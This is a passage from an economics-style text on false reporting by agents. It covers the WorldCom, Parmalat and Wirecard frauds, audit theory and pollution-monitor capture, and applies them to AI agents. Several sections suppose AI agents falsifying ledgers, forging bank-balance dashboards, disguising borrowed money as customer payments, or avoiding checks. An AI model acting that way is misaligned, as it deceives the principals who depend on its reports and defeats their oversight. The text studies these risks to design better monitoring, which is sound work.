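WorldCom grew by buying other telephone companies, often with its own shares, so it needed a high share price. In July 2000, it had to abandon a merger with its rival Sprint because of antitrust objections. The telecommunications market was also getting worse, but the chief executive, Bernard Ebbers, kept promising rapid growth.

WorldCom's largest expense was line costs, the fees it paid other carriers to use their networks. If a customer in Chicago called Paris, WorldCom might have to pay both a local company in Chicago and a French one. These fees made up about half of its expenses, and analysts paid close attention to their ratio to revenue. *Report of Investigation* (Beresford, Katzenbach and Rogers, 2003), by three new directors whom the board had appointed to investigate, describes how managers held the reported ratio at about 42 per cent when the true figure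 was often above 50.

In 1999 and 2000, WorldCom's managers lowered reported expenses by releasing reserves. A telephone company that expects bills of $100 million sets that amount aside as an expense before the bills arrive. If the bills come to only $92 million, it can properly release the other $8 million, which lowers its expenses for that quarter. WorldCom's managers released reserves without checking whether the company still needed them, saved genuine surpluses for bad quarters, and used reserves set aside for other purposes. These releases and one similar adjustment cut reported line costs by about $3.3 billion, but few large reserves remained by the end of 2000.

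In early 2001, the finance chief, Scott Sullivan, and the controller, David Myers, told the managers responsible for line costs to bring the ratio back to its level of a year earlier. That level had depended on released reserves, and staff who worked on the plan called it pure fantasy. On 17 April, with the quarter's ratio heading for about 50 per cent, one senior manager wrote that his group had "turned over all the rocks". On 20 April, the accounting department posted an entry that reduced line costs by $771 million, and on 26 April WorldCom announced a ratio of 42 per cent.

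The size of such an entry follows from the target. If line costs are L and revenue is R, the managers need to remove

L − 0.42R.

The figures for that quarter imply revenue of about $9.8 billion and true line costs of about $4.88 billion. To report line costs at 42 per cent of revenue, or about $4.11 billion, the managers had to remove about $770 million from them.

They took $227 million of this from another reserve and booked the other $544 million of fees as investment in unfinished construction. An ordinary expense reduces profit immediately, while the cost of an asset reduces it gradually over the years the company uses the asset. Booking the fees as an asset therefore raised the quarter's pre-tax profit by $544 million. WorldCom booked another $560 million, $743 million, $841 million and $818 million of fees as assets in the next four quarters, about $3.5 billion in all. In three of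 the five quarters, this turned a loss into a profit. For the first quarter of 2002, WorldCom reported a pre-tax profit of $240 million instead of a loss of $578 million.

Sullivan later argued that the fees were for spare network capacity that would earn revenue in future. An accounting manager had suggested treating this capacity as an asset in July 2000, but Myers and the head of general accounting had rejected the idea because they found no support for it in accounting rules. The amounts don't fit Sullivan's explanation either. In the spring of 2001, managers had found about $971 million of costs that WorldCom might defer over the whole year, but it then booked almost $2.7 billion of fees as assets. Beresford and colleagues concluded that the only consistent result of the entries was a ratio of 42 per cent.

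The ratio was calculated anew each quarter, so the managers had to make a new entry every time just to keep it level. If they had stopped, it would have jumped by about eight percentage points and investors would have asked why. Myers later told WorldCom's new auditors that the practice was wrong but had been difficult to stop.

### What happened to the cash

WorldCom had paid the fees, so calling them investment didn't change how much cash it had. It only moved the payments to another section of the cash flow statement, which has sections for operations, investment and financing. Enron's prepays moved money between a different pair of sections. The table shows a hypothetical company that collects 100 from customers, pays 50 in fees, spends 30 on equipment and borrows 10.

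| How the company records it | Cash from operations | Investment | Borrowing | Change in cash | Operations minus investment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctly | 50 | 30 | 10 | 30 | 20 |
| WorldCom's way: 8 of the fees as equipment | 58 | 38 | 10 | 30 | 20 |
| Enron's way: the loan as a trade | 60 | 30 | 0 | 30 | 30 |

Cash rises by 30 in every row, so neither company needed to forge a bank balance, unlike some other fraudsters. A reader who subtracts investment from operating cash reverses the effect of WorldCom's method but not Enron's. To detect a prepay, she would have to know that the trade was a loan, which the banks knew but Enron concealed in its published accounts. WorldCom's earlier releases of reserves don't appear in the table because they raised profit without moving any cash.

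For the first quarter of 2001, WorldCom reported capital spending of $2.235 billion when it had spent $1.691 billion. The board had ordered cuts in capital spending, and the reported figures were falling as it expected, so the extra investment was less likely to look suspicious. The actual cuts were much deeper, which left room to hide the fees. A director who knew what the engineers were buying might have noticed.

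### Who checked WorldCom, and who found out

The board had given WorldCom's managers strong reasons to inflate results. Its bonus plan rewarded short-term revenue growth. Ebbers had also borrowed heavily against his WorldCom shares, so if their price fell, his lenders would demand money he didn't have. The board authorised more than $400 million in company loans and guarantees so that he wouldn't have to sell the shares. Beresford and colleagues note that the largest part of the fraud took place when this pressure was greatest. They found no direct evidence that Ebbers knew about the fees booked as assets, although Sullivan said he did.

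The directors saw detailed financial presentations, but the managers supplied the figures and had chosen them to look normal. The audit committee, the directors responsible for checking the accounts, met for as little as three to five hours a year.

Arthur Andersen was WorldCom's auditor too. WorldCom's staff repeatedly refused to give it access to the computerised ledger, and they altered documents before handing them over. In August 2001, Andersen planned to test some of the construction accounts where the managers had put the fees. Within weeks, the staff had moved the fees elsewhere, dividing most of the first quarter's amount into ten assets of exactly $54.4 million each. Andersen privately rated WorldCom a "maximum risk" client but didn't tell the audit committee, and it never judged the risk of fraud to be more than moderate. Auditors' own incentives partly explain such failures, but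 WorldCom's managers also worked hard to mislead Andersen.

The lack of unusual changes in the accounts also reassured Andersen. Market prices were collapsing, so it should have found the steadiness suspicious. WorldCom's managers reported the same ratio however high the fees rose. Similarly, when forging is easy and the principal expects it, an agent under the best linear contract makes the same report however little work it has done.

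Outsiders could also have compared WorldCom with Sprint, whose line costs averaged over 49 per cent of revenue in the same period. This wouldn't have proved fraud, because WorldCom could have pointed to its long-standing claim that its acquisitions made its network cheaper to run. The fall in its share price was an ambiguous warning, since AT&T, Sprint and WorldCom all lost at least three quarters of their value between January 2000 and June 2002. The rating agencies kept WorldCom's more than $30 billion of debt at investment grade until 9 May 2002.

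Accurate figures existed inside the company all along. In late 2001, a manager wrote a report showing the reported ratio of 42 per cent next to a "normalized" one of 48 to 51 per cent, and Sullivan and Myers received copies. The manager's department also kept two versions of its capital spending report, one with the false entries and one without. The managers controlled who could see these records, and the principals had no access to them.

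The false entries also created work for people who hadn't ordered them. Each one changed the main ledger, so staff in Mississippi and Texas had to adjust the asset database and the capital spending reports to match. By the second quarter of 2001, some were sharing their concerns with each other. One manager, Brian Higgins, began looking for another job. He refused to allocate the fourth quarter's entry to the parts of the business, so his boss did it himself. For the first quarter of 2002, two directors in the accounting departments wouldn't arrange the entry, but a third employee eventually made it. Higgins's boss went along again because he feared losing his job would endanger his immigration status.

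None of these refusals stopped an entry. The dissenters believed the internal auditors worked for Sullivan, which was largely true, and didn't know where else to complain. In July 2001, Myers had an employee block the internal auditors from the accounts that contained the managers' adjustments. The auditors found references to the entries late that year while reviewing capital spending. They returned to the subject in the spring of 2002, after Ebbers had left, and kept going even though Sullivan and Myers discouraged them. Myers finally admitted he couldn't support the entries. The audit committee acted quickly once it knew, and on 25 June WorldCom announced that it had misreported $3.852 billion.

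The false entries eventually totaled $9.25 billion. That figure measures the error in the accounts, not investors' losses, which came from acting on those accounts. In July 2001, for example, WorldCom used its stock to buy Intermedia, another telecommunications company, in a deal worth about $6 billion, so Intermedia's owners accepted shares in a company whose latest published profit was false. WorldCom later wrote off about $80 billion of assets, but most of that can't have come from $9.25 billion of false entries.

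Enron's losses stopped growing when its credit ran out. At WorldCom, employees exposed the fraud before the bankruptcy, but the rating agencies had already begun cutting the company's credit rating. The managers had been making improper entries for three years, and the ratio should have prompted questions much earlier. If the internal auditors had found the entries later, investors might never have learned about them. Sullivan had said he intended to include the inflated assets in a large restructuring charge later in 2002, and investors would have seen only a big write-off in a bad year for the industry.

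### How much fraud stays hidden

Two notorious cases can't show how often managers get away with falsifying results. Dyck and colleagues began with 2,171 US lawsuits from 1996 to 2004 in which shareholders accused a company of misleading them. They kept those against large American companies, except for suits that were dismissed or settled for small sums. For each of the remaining 216 cases, they read about 800 news items to find out who first exposed the problem.

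Employees revealed 17 per cent of the cases, the media and industry regulators 13 per cent each, auditors 10 per cent, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets, 7 per cent. These seem to be shares of only the cases revealed by people outside the company's formal governance. Business Ethics' *Who Detects Corporate Fraud?* (2010) lists 152 such cases and 64 that came to light through internal governance, and its percentages for the first group alone add up to about 100.

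Employees come across evidence of fraud during their normal work, so finding it takes little effort, but reporting it can do them serious harm. Of the employee whistleblowers named in the press, 82 per cent alleged that they had lost their jobs, resigned under pressure or had their duties significantly changed. Money seems to encourage employees to report fraud. In healthcare, where whistleblowers can often claim a share of what the government recovers, employees revealed 41 per cent of the frauds, compared with 14 per cent in other industries. The true share for employees may be higher, because some of the journalists may have received secret tips from them.

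The same three economists later estimated how many frauds go undetected. Arthur Andersen collapsed after the Enron scandal, and its clients had to find new auditors. Journalists, investors and the new auditors examined these companies with unusual suspicion. Suppose they find fraud at 9 per cent of former Andersen clients, but only 3 per cent of other companies are caught. If both groups were equally dishonest beforehand, and the extra scrutiny uncovered every fraud among Andersen's clients, then ordinary scrutiny catches only a third of frauds.

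The economists compared 353 former Andersen clients with 2,404 other companies, counting only misconduct that began before the end of November 2001 and came to light by the end of 2003. The detection rate ranged from 29 to 52 per cent depending on how they defined misconduct, and their best estimate is 33 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 24 to 45. In an average year, about 3.4 per cent of large companies were committing securities fraud that later came to light. Dividing by 0.33 gives an estimate of about 10 per cent for all such fraud, detected or not, with an interval of 7 to 14. These are alleged frauds, since such cases nearly always settle before a court decides whether anyone meant to deceive.

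They offer some evidence that Andersen's clients were as dishonest as other companies. Andersen's clients had looked no more suspicious before the scandal, and detection rates for the two groups were similar again after 2003. The extra scrutiny probably missed some frauds, in which case even more than two thirds normally stay hidden. But a new auditor could blame any problem on Andersen, so it had reason to call a debatable judgement a mistake. If that happened often, the method overstates how much misconduct other companies were hiding.

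To estimate the cost, the economists assumed that a detected fraud costs shareholders 25 per cent of a company's value and an undetected one about 11 per cent. The average across all frauds is about 16 per cent, so if a tenth of companies are committing fraud, the annual loss is 1.6 per cent of the value of all listed companies, or $254 billion in 2004. The estimate for undetected fraud is the weakest part, because it comes from the poor returns of companies that a statistical formula marks as likely manipulators. Even so, a loss of 1.6 per cent a year suggests that, despite disasters like Enron, shareholders got a great deal of value from companies whose managers wrote their own results.

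### Where the comparison with AI agents fails

WorldCom's managers needed help from staff in several departments. When someone refused, as Higgins did, the managers found someone more obliging, but many people still knew something about the false entries and could tell the internal auditors. An AI agent with permission to edit the ledger, the asset database and the press release could make all three agree without asking anyone. A company that replaces such staff with copies of one AI model can't assume that the copies would object or tell the auditors.

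WorldCom's managers also had reason to fear prison. When the head of general accounting saw a report that left out the latest false entry, he e-mailed Myers, "Where do I sign my confession?" That fear didn't stop him or his colleagues, and Ebbers later received a 25-year prison sentence. But fear of prison may deter other managers, who never appear in studies of fraud. A court can't imprison an AI agent, though it can imprison people who use one to commit fraud.

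In other ways, an AI agent is easier to check than a finance chief. A company can give an agent the same task many times and test it on tasks whose answers the company already knows, whereas shareholders couldn't ask Sullivan to repeat a quarter under observation. The company can also check the agent's claims against an execution log, as long as the agent can't deny auditors access to the log, as Myers did with the accounts in July 2001.

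## Cash and market prices as outside evidence

An execution log records what an agent did, but most principals care more about the results. Outsiders can provide evidence of those results through whether customers pay and how traders price a company's shares. An agent can influence these payments and prices, but it doesn't generate them itself.

### When a second signal is worth using

A principal who already has a report can use the informativeness principle to decide whether to add such evidence. Holmström (1979), in *Moral hazard and observability*, proves that a second signal y is worth using alongside a first signal x unless the probability of seeing the two together splits into

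f(x, y; a) = g(x, y) × h(x; a),

where a is the agent's hidden action. If it does split this way, the action affects only the part that depends on x alone, so someone who knows x learns nothing more about the action from y. In every other case, a contract that uses both signals can make the principal and the agent better off.

In Holmström's example, a repairman's pay depends on how long a machine runs, but the machine can also stop because of a part he doesn't maintain. Knowing which part failed helps the owner tell whether the breakdown reflects the repairman's work, and the repairman should earn more if the fault was outside his control.

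A second copy of the agent's report fails this test. A bank balance passes it, because customers' payments depend on the work and not on what the agent wrote about it. In the model from the first section, suppose the balance equals e plus luck, and the agent can't falsify it. A principal who pays for both the report and the balance can achieve a surplus of

S/(2(1 + S)), where S = k + 1/(ρσ²).

Here σ² measures the luck in the balance and ρ the agent's dislike of risk. With the report alone, S was k, so adding the balance has the same effect as making forgery harder. The table gives illustrative values for a noisy balance (ρσ² = 10) and a clearer one (ρσ² = 1).

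| Falsification cost k | Surplus, report only | With a noisy balance | With a clearer balance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.33 |
| 0.1 | 0.045 | 0.083 | 0.26 |
| 0.01 | 0.005 | 0.050 | 0.25 |

The noisy balance adds little to the surplus when forging is expensive, but raises it tenfold when k is 0.01. Even if forging were free, the surplus with the noisy balance would be about 0.045.

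Holmström also considers how a principal can save on checking. She can look at the second signal only after a bad result, or she can look at random. Checking only after bad results makes sense when the agent can't alter the results, but an agent that writes its own can avoid checks by never reporting a bad one. Random checks avoid this problem because they don't depend on what the agent reports.

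Even informative evidence is worthless if the principal can no longer act on it. Chaigneau, Edmans and Gottlieb (2017), in *The Value of Performance Signals Under Contracting Constraints*, show this for contracts that limit how far pay can move. If an agent already earns nothing after a bad report, the principal can't cut its pay further when she finds an empty bank account. Likewise, a principal who has spent her whole budget gains little from learning that no customer ever paid.

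An agent can also change the bank balance without forging anything, for example by paying suppliers late or offering discounts to customers who pay early. *Contracting on Aggregated Accounting Estimates* (Bonham and Riggs-Cragun, 2021) studies an agent who can shape all the signals together. It concludes that the principal should estimate each thing she values and weight it by its value to her rather than by how precisely she can measure it. A bank balance is very precise, but a company that also values its suppliers' goodwill shouldn't judge an agent by it alone.

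### How late payments can limit the loss

Customers often pay long after the agent has reported success. Consider a company that gives an AI agent 2 million a month to build and run an online service. The agent reports excellent progress and promises that customers will soon pay. The company will stop the funding if the promised cash doesn't arrive, but it needs six months to learn this. However impressive the reports are, it can lose at most

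2 million × 6 = 12 million,

plus whatever the agent can sell or pledge. This example is an illustration, as are the variations below.

| Situation | The most the company can lose |
|---|---|
| The agent has nothing to sell or pledge | 12 million |
| It can sell equipment for 3 million and borrow 5 million against a building | 20 million |
| Customers don't have to pay for five years | 120 million |
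| It returns 0.5 million a month disguised as customers' payments | 1.5 million a month, with no end |

The falsification cost k doesn't appear in the calculation, so making reports easier to forge makes no difference as long as the cash evidence stays genuine. When the principal paid for reports, her loss could grow without limit if she misjudged k.

That requires the company to hold the account and read the balance itself. The payments must also come from customers, not from the agent's borrowing or the company's funding, as in the last row. An agent that can secretly borrow 5 million can imitate customer payments of 0.5 million a month for ten months. During that time, the company releases another 20 million and gets 5 million back, and the lenders may never recover their money. The calculation leaves out their loss and any other harm to third parties.

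The company also has to stop when the cash doesn't arrive. The agent will probably have an explanation, such as a large customer who pays next quarter, and every month of believing that explanation costs the company another 2 million.

The limit applies to each agent separately, so ten agents could lose 120 million, and ten copies of one model may well fail together. If the company replaces each failed agent with a new one, it can lose 12 million every six months for as long as it keeps trying. If a success is worth 60 million after costs, the company breaks even when one attempt in six succeeds.

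### Parmalat's bank account

Enron and WorldCom moved real cash between sections of their cash flow statements, but the Italian dairy company Parmalat reported cash that didn't exist. Its books showed 4.2 billion euros of cash and similar assets in 2003, and about 3.9 billion of that was supposedly in a Bank of America account belonging to Bonlat, a subsidiary in the Cayman Islands. Shareholders alleged in a complaint that the missing account made up almost 40 per cent of Parmalat's assets, according to the Stanford Securities Class Action Clearinghouse.

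*Corporate Governance Failures* (Storelli, 2005) describes how the managers created the account with a scanner, a computer and a printer. They also needed transactions to explain where the money had come from. In one, Bonlat supposedly sold a Cuban state importer 300,000 tons of powdered milk for $620 million, which the finance chief, Fausto Tonna, later said would have been enough to make 60 gallons of milk for every Cuban.

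Bonlat's auditor, the Italian affiliate of Grant Thornton, relied on a forged bank letter, dated 6 March 2003, that appeared to confirm the balance. Accountancy Age's *Auditor caught up in Parmalat black hole* reports that the truth emerged when Grant Thornton wrote to the bank, which replied that it had no such account. The forged letter had come from the people under audit, because Parmalat controlled the channel between bank and auditor in the first exchange but not in the second.

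Grant Thornton sent its query in December 2003 under pressure from the Italian market regulator. Another auditor, Deloitte, had already refused to certify the accounts because it lacked information about a different Parmalat investment. Parmalat executives later testified that two Grant Thornton partners had helped to set up the fraud, which the partners denied. If the testimony is true, being able to contact the bank directly would have helped little, because the auditor did not want to do so.

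Investors had become suspicious much earlier. In 2001, they asked Parmalat why it kept borrowing when it had so much cash. According to the SEC's *First Amended Complaint* against the company, Parmalat replied that it held the cash "for several reasons" and had "never squandered" it. Parmalat also claimed in 2003 to have spent 2.9 billion euros of its spare cash buying back its own debt. The holders of that debt could have contradicted this, since Parmalat still owed them the money.

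Parmalat's lenders had received real payments, but these were poor evidence of a healthy business. The company raised 13.2 billion euros from outsiders between 1990 and 2003 and used new borrowing to pay interest and replace old debts, so interest that arrived on time might have come from another lender. In December 2003, Parmalat struggled to find 150 million euros to repay a bond, although its books showed 28 times that amount. The recorded balance didn't help, because the bondholders had to be paid in real money.

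### Wirecard's trustee accounts

The German payments company Wirecard collapsed in June 2020 after the discovery that 1.9 billion euros were missing from trustee accounts in Asia. (A trustee holds money on behalf of someone else.) Söller reports in *Wirecard-Prozess* that the auditor EY had approved Wirecard's accounts year after year, and that the German regulator BaFin hadn't noticed the false figures either.

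Wirecard recorded the business behind this money mainly through three partner companies in Dubai, Singapore and the Philippines, which supposedly processed card payments for it. The presiding judge in the Munich fraud trial said the court had found no sign that the business existed, according to Rhein-Zeitung's *Wirecard-Prozess*. Wirecard's former chief executive, Markus Braun, maintains that it was real and that others stole the profits without his knowledge. The court plans to give its verdict on 14 January 2027, according to Heute's *Vor Wirecard-Urteil* (2026).

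Invented profits never turn into cash, so a company that reports them eventually has to explain where the money is. Wirecard said it was in accounts held by a trustee, which explained why it hadn't reached the company's own accounts. This arrangement also placed a trustee between the banks and Wirecard's auditor, EY. The Financial Times reported in June 2020 that for three years EY had relied on documents and screenshots from the trustee and Wirecard, without checking with the Singapore bank that supposedly held much of the money.

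A company that uses AI agents can easily create the same weakness. If an agent collects the bank balance through the company's banking software and copies it to a dashboard, the dashboard balance is an authored signal, even though the bank's own record is exogenous. A manager can avoid this by logging in to the bank herself. If someone else supposedly holds the money, she can ask for a payment into an account the agent can't reach, because the agent can produce a false statement in seconds but would need real money to make the payment.

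### How independent a share price is

Share prices can react long before customers pay, because traders buy and sell on what they expect. But traders base their expectations partly on the company's own reports. If those reports were their only source, anyone who had read them could work out the price, and the price would fail Holmström's test.

At Parmalat, several opinions that looked separate depended on the same accounts. The auditors certified them, the rating agencies relied on the certified accounts, and the banks and investors relied on the ratings. Standard & Poor's kept Parmalat's debt at investment grade until 9 December 2003. Share traders did respond to Parmalat's borrowing, which the company couldn't hide. The share price fell in April 2002, when Parmalat issued a €306 million bond even though its books showed plenty of cash. It fell again in February 2003 on rumours of another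 bond.

The career concerns model can show how much independent evidence helps. The worker is now a manager, the employers are traders, and her pay follows the traders' estimate of her ability. If they see only her report, she earns 0.5 for an extra unit of work or falsification, as the worker did. If they also get evidence from customers and suppliers that is as noisy as the report but that she can't falsify, their best estimate puts a weight of one third on each source. An extra unit of work then raises both signals and earns her 2/3, while a unit of falsification raises only the report and earns her 1/3. The total cost of falsifying drops from 0.125/k to about 0.056/k, and she works harder.

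Someone has to pay for that evidence, though. Sanford Grossman and Joseph Stiglitz argued in 1980 that share prices can't contain everything traders could learn. If they did, traders could read it from the price for free and nobody would pay for research. But without research, the price would have nothing to convey. In their model, traders therefore buy research only until it no longer pays, at which point

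(uncertainty given the price) / (uncertainty after research) = exp(2ρc),

where c is the cost of research, ρ is the traders' dislike of risk, and variance measures uncertainty. Take a share for which research could remove half of the uncertainty. If ρc is 0.1, the price conveys about 78 per cent of what research would reveal. If ρc is 0.3, it conveys only 18 per cent, and above about 0.35 nobody does any research. An agent that forges customer references and invoices makes research more expensive, so the price becomes less informative just when the reports are least reliable. AI may also make research cheaper for traders, and which effect is larger remains an open question.

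Traders who find problems must also be able to act on them, which they can do by short selling: selling borrowed shares in the hope of buying them back at a lower price. In February 2019, after press reports of irregularities at Wirecard, the German financial regulator BaFin banned new short positions in its shares for two months. About 50,000 shareholders will probably recover nothing, according to Stuttgarter Zeitung's *Wirecard-Prozess in München* (2026).

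### Agents who move the price

Managers paid in shares have a reason to distort the share price. In a 2006 model by Eitan Goldman and Steve Slezak, share pay leads managers to work harder but also to spend company resources on misreporting. The possibility of misreporting therefore affects how much share pay owners should offer. Goldman and Slezak also find that rules intended to reduce misreporting can increase it.

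The model of falsified reports suggests how such a rule could partly backfire. When a tougher penalty raises k from 0.01 to 1, the principal trusts the report more and raises the slope from 0.01 to 0.5. The agent falsifies less, but the cost of its falsification rises from 0.005 to 0.125. The principal is still better off because the agent does far more real work. Someone who looked only at the cost of falsification would wrongly conclude that the penalty had failed.

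An agent with money can also raise a price directly by buying shares. If each share it buys raises the price by q, it must buy m/q shares to raise the price by m. It overpays by m/2 per share on average, so if the price falls back before it sells, it loses

m²/(2q).

The cost of buying enough shares to raise the price by m is the falsification cost km²/2, with k = 1/q. Here q is the price increase per share bought. In a busy market where buying 10,000 shares raises the price by a cent, raising it by a dollar costs $500,000. In a quieter market where 1,000 shares have that effect, it costs only $50,000. A manager about to sell a million of her own shares might find either worthwhile. If the agent buys with the principal's money, the principal bears the cost, and it no longer deters the agent.

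### Harm that reaches neither the bank nor the market

The car makers who fitted defeat devices collected real money from customers who wanted the cars. The people who breathed the exhaust weren't part of the sale, so the harm to them didn't show up in the makers' bank accounts. A share price reflects this kind of harm only to the extent that traders expect the company to pay for it. If a company does 100 million of damage to outsiders and traders see a one-in-ten chance that it will have to pay in full, its market value falls by 10 million. It doesn't fall at all if traders don't know about the damage.

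Harm that takes years to appear also has little effect on a company's market price. Suppose a coding agent saves time now by writing software that the company will have to replace in twenty years at a cost of 100 million. At a discount rate of 8 per cent, even traders who knew this would take only about 21 million off the company's value today. The cost would not appear in the bank balance for twenty years, and by then the manager who approved the software would probably have left.

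Other work is never sold. A hospital may use an AI agent to summarise patients' records, and a chemical company may use one to test its alarms. Traders have little reason to investigate the summaries or the tests unless they expect an expensive accident.

An agent's mistakes can even improve the cash figures. If a government office uses an agent to assess benefit claims, and the agent wrongly rejects a tenth of them, the office spends less. The rejected claimants may complain, but some won't know the decision was wrong. To find those cases, someone has to reassess a sample of the rejected claims.

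## Audits and automatic monitors against false reports

Reassessing a sample of rejected benefit claims is a form of audit, in which the principal pays to learn whether particular reports are true. She can rarely afford to audit every report, so she must choose which to check and how often.

### Which reports to check

Townsend (1979), in *Optimal Contracts and Competitive Markets with Costly State Verification*, studied this choice for two parties, one of whom has a risky income that the other can learn only through a costly audit. Suppose a lender finances a shop whose yearly takings are equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 100, and the owner agrees to pay back 50. If she pays, the lender never looks at her books. If she says she can't, he audits them at a cost of 5 and takes everything the shop has earned. An owner with takings of 80 gains nothing by claiming 60, because she owes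 50 either way. If she claims 30, the audit reveals the other 50 and she loses the full 80. She therefore reports honestly, and the lender has to audit in only half of all years. (This example and the calculations below are illustrations.)

Townsend found that if audits never make mistakes and follow a fixed rule, the best contract is an ordinary loan, with bankruptcy as the audit.

The lender doesn't need to check good reports because the owner has to pay 50 in cash when making one. A coding agent pays nothing when it reports success, so its principal should check claims of success. She can usually accept an admission of failure without checking, unless the agent benefits from looking less capable than it is.

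Townsend also showed that the lender may not need to audit every bad report. Suppose takings are either 20 or 100, and the owner owes 20 in a bad year and 60 in a good one. After a good year, she keeps 40 if she tells the truth. If she claims to have taken only 20, she keeps 80 if the lender doesn't audit her and nothing if he does. With a 50 per cent chance of an audit, lying leaves her with 40 on average, no more than honesty does. The lender can therefore audit half of the bad reports at random and halve his auditing costs. Dilip Mookherjee and Ivan Png found in 1989 that random audits are generally best when the agent dislikes risk, and that the principal should reward an agent when an audit confirms her report.

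### How often to check

Let G be what an agent gains from a false report, P the total it loses if an audit exposes the lie, and p the chance of an audit. Lying doesn't pay if

p × P ≥ G.

With a gain of 100 and a largest possible penalty of 400, the principal has to audit 25 per cent of reports. If forged papers pass an audit with probability q, the condition becomes

p × (1 − q) × P ≥ G.

| Chance that forged papers pass | Share of reports to audit |
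|---|---|
| 0% | 25% |
| 50% | 50% |
| 75% | 100% |
| 90% | No share is enough |

In the last row, an agent who lies gains 100 and loses only 40 on average, even if the principal always audits. To deter lying, the principal would have to raise the penalty to 1,000 or reduce the gain from a good report to 40, but the smaller gain would also weaken the agent's reason to work.

Audits deter forgery less when they also condemn some honest reports, because honesty no longer fully protects the agent. If half of all forgeries pass an audit, wrongly condemning 10 per cent of honest reports raises the share of reports the principal needs to audit from 50 to 62.5 per cent.

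The agent also has to believe that the audits will happen. Lacker (1989), in *Limited Commitment and Costly Enforcement*, considers a principal who can't commit to auditing and decides whether to audit only after seeing what the agent pays. The shop's lender still has a reason to audit, because each audit costs him 5 and recovers 25 on average. Lacker finds that a debt contract remains best if neither side acts at random.

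If a principal's audits of claims of success deter every lie, each audit costs money and finds nothing, so she will be tempted to skip them. Agents who expect her to skip them will start lying again. She can avoid this by paying for the audits in advance and letting software choose which claims to audit.

### Who pays the auditor

The auditor is also an agent and can falsely confirm a false report. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories with a high potential to pollute must submit a yearly audit of their emissions. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor, as Enron and WorldCom did. Factories reported paying about 24,000 rupees for an audit, but a proper one cost roughly 40,000 at a textile plant, so some auditors probably never took all the samples.

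*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year test of a different arrangement on 473 plants. For about half of the plants, chosen at random, the researchers assigned the auditor by lottery and paid a fixed 45,000 rupees from a central fund. Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat 20 per cent of these auditors' readings. In the second year, the auditors' pay also depended on how closely their readings matched the colleges'. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000. The other plants kept the old system, and the colleges checked a sample of them near the end of the experiment.

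Under the old system, auditors reported that 93 per cent of plants met the limit for particulate matter, a mixture of dust and soot, but the colleges found that 59 per cent of readings exceeded it. Almost three quarters of the auditors' readings were between 75 and 100 per cent of the limit, compared with 19 per cent of the colleges'. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported about 29 per cent of readings as compliant.

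The new arrangement reduced these false reports by about 80 per cent. Some auditors worked under both systems at once and reported more pollution at the plants under the new one. The improvement therefore came from the rules and not just from better auditors.

Plants under the new system also polluted less, with average emissions 0.21 standard deviations below those of the other plants six months after the last audits. The dirtiest plants accounted for most of the reduction, and the share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed. This fits the regulator's habit of reserving its harshest penalties for plants far over the limit. It had cut off water or electricity to about a tenth of the plants in the year before the experiment, so plants had good reason to fear an accurate report.

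Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes as a package, so they can't say how much each one contributed. Payment for accuracy probably helped, because reported pollution under the new system jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations when that payment began. The colleges' visits may have helped separately, since auditors also became more accurate at plants under the old system after a recent check on one of their clients.

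A check on one reading in five could have a large effect because an auditor's accuracy score set the fee for every audit. An auditor with ten plants would lose 175,000 rupees, about seven times the usual price of an audit, by falling from the most accurate half to the least accurate quarter. The lottery and the central fund also kept plants from rewarding lenient auditors by rehiring them.

### Monitors that send their own readings

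From about 2012, China's central government removed local officials from the reporting of air pollution by having monitoring stations send it their readings automatically and in real time. Before that, the officials' own environmental bureaus collected the readings and submitted them without validation, even though the officials' promotion depended partly on local pollution. The bureaus could leave out the dirtiest hours or enter a lower number.

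*Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?* (Greenstone, He and colleagues, 2022) compared readings just before and after each station switched to automatic monitoring. Across 654 stations, reported levels of PM10 (particles up to 10 micrometres across) immediately rose by 35 per cent and stayed higher. An earlier version of the paper gives the increase as 35 micrograms per cubic metre, against a later average of 99.5, so the old readings had been about a third too low. The instruments for PM10 hadn't changed, and satellite measurements of haze showed no jump at the switch, so the air itself probably hadn't become dirtier.

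The size of the distortion varied between cities. Of the 74 cities with separate estimates, 33 had clearly underreported pollution, and underreporting tended to be worse in poorer and more polluted cities. If the central government had added the average error to every city's figures, it would still have misjudged which cities needed help most. Residents also lacked accurate information. Online searches for face masks and air filters rose sharply after automation, although a publicity campaign about pollution could explain some of the increase.

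Automatic reporting protects a reading only after the instrument records it, so officials could still tamper with the air that reached the instrument. Some had staff spray water near the sensors, and officials in Xi'an stuffed cotton or gauze into the samplers. In 2016, China's central government handed the stations to six private firms, which it chose and paid.

Fisman, Wang and Ye (2026) report in *Strategic Capture of Monitors* that local governments also found a way to pay these firms, by buying other equipment and services from the firm that ran their city's monitors. The chance of such a contract in a given quarter rose by 16.6 percentage points after the reform, against a base rate of 12.5 per cent. The increase occurred only in cities whose leaders were still young enough for promotion. After a city signed a contract with its monitoring firm, reported pollution fell but satellite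 readings didn't.

Fisman and colleagues roughly estimate that collusion undid 65 to 130 per cent of the reform's improvement in the cities that signed these contracts. Cities chose when to sign, so the timing wasn't random, but the researchers argue that this probably makes their estimate too low. Local authorities also took less action against air polluters within 15 kilometres of a monitor. The false readings thus made it easier for officials to tolerate pollution.

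Even a genuine reading covers only the place and time in which the instrument operates. *Achieving Air Pollution Control Targets with Technology-Aided Monitoring* finds that Chinese local governments concentrated their efforts near automated monitors, where pollution fell by 3.2 per cent compared with areas farther away. The improvement was real, but people who lived elsewhere missed out. In the United States, *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring* examines a monitor in Jersey City that took 33 per cent fewer samples on days when the authorities had forecast bad air. Switching a monitor off at such times can keep high pollution out of the record without anyone forging a reading.

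### Altered test answers and inflated growth figures

In Chicago's public schools, teachers who administered a standardised test could change their pupils' answers before handing in the papers. Brian Jacob and Steven Levitt looked for classes where many pupils gave the same unlikely series of answers and scores rose sharply one year and fell back the next. In 2003, they estimated that teachers or administrators had cheated in at least 4 to 5 per cent of elementary classrooms each year. Cheating became more common when low scores had more serious consequences for pupils and schools.

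The school system then used their method to choose classes for a retest in 2002, with outside staff controlling the papers. It also retested classes with large gains but no suspicious answers, and some classes picked at random. Scores in the suspected classes fell by about a year's worth of progress, while the classes with large but unsuspicious gains kept most of them.

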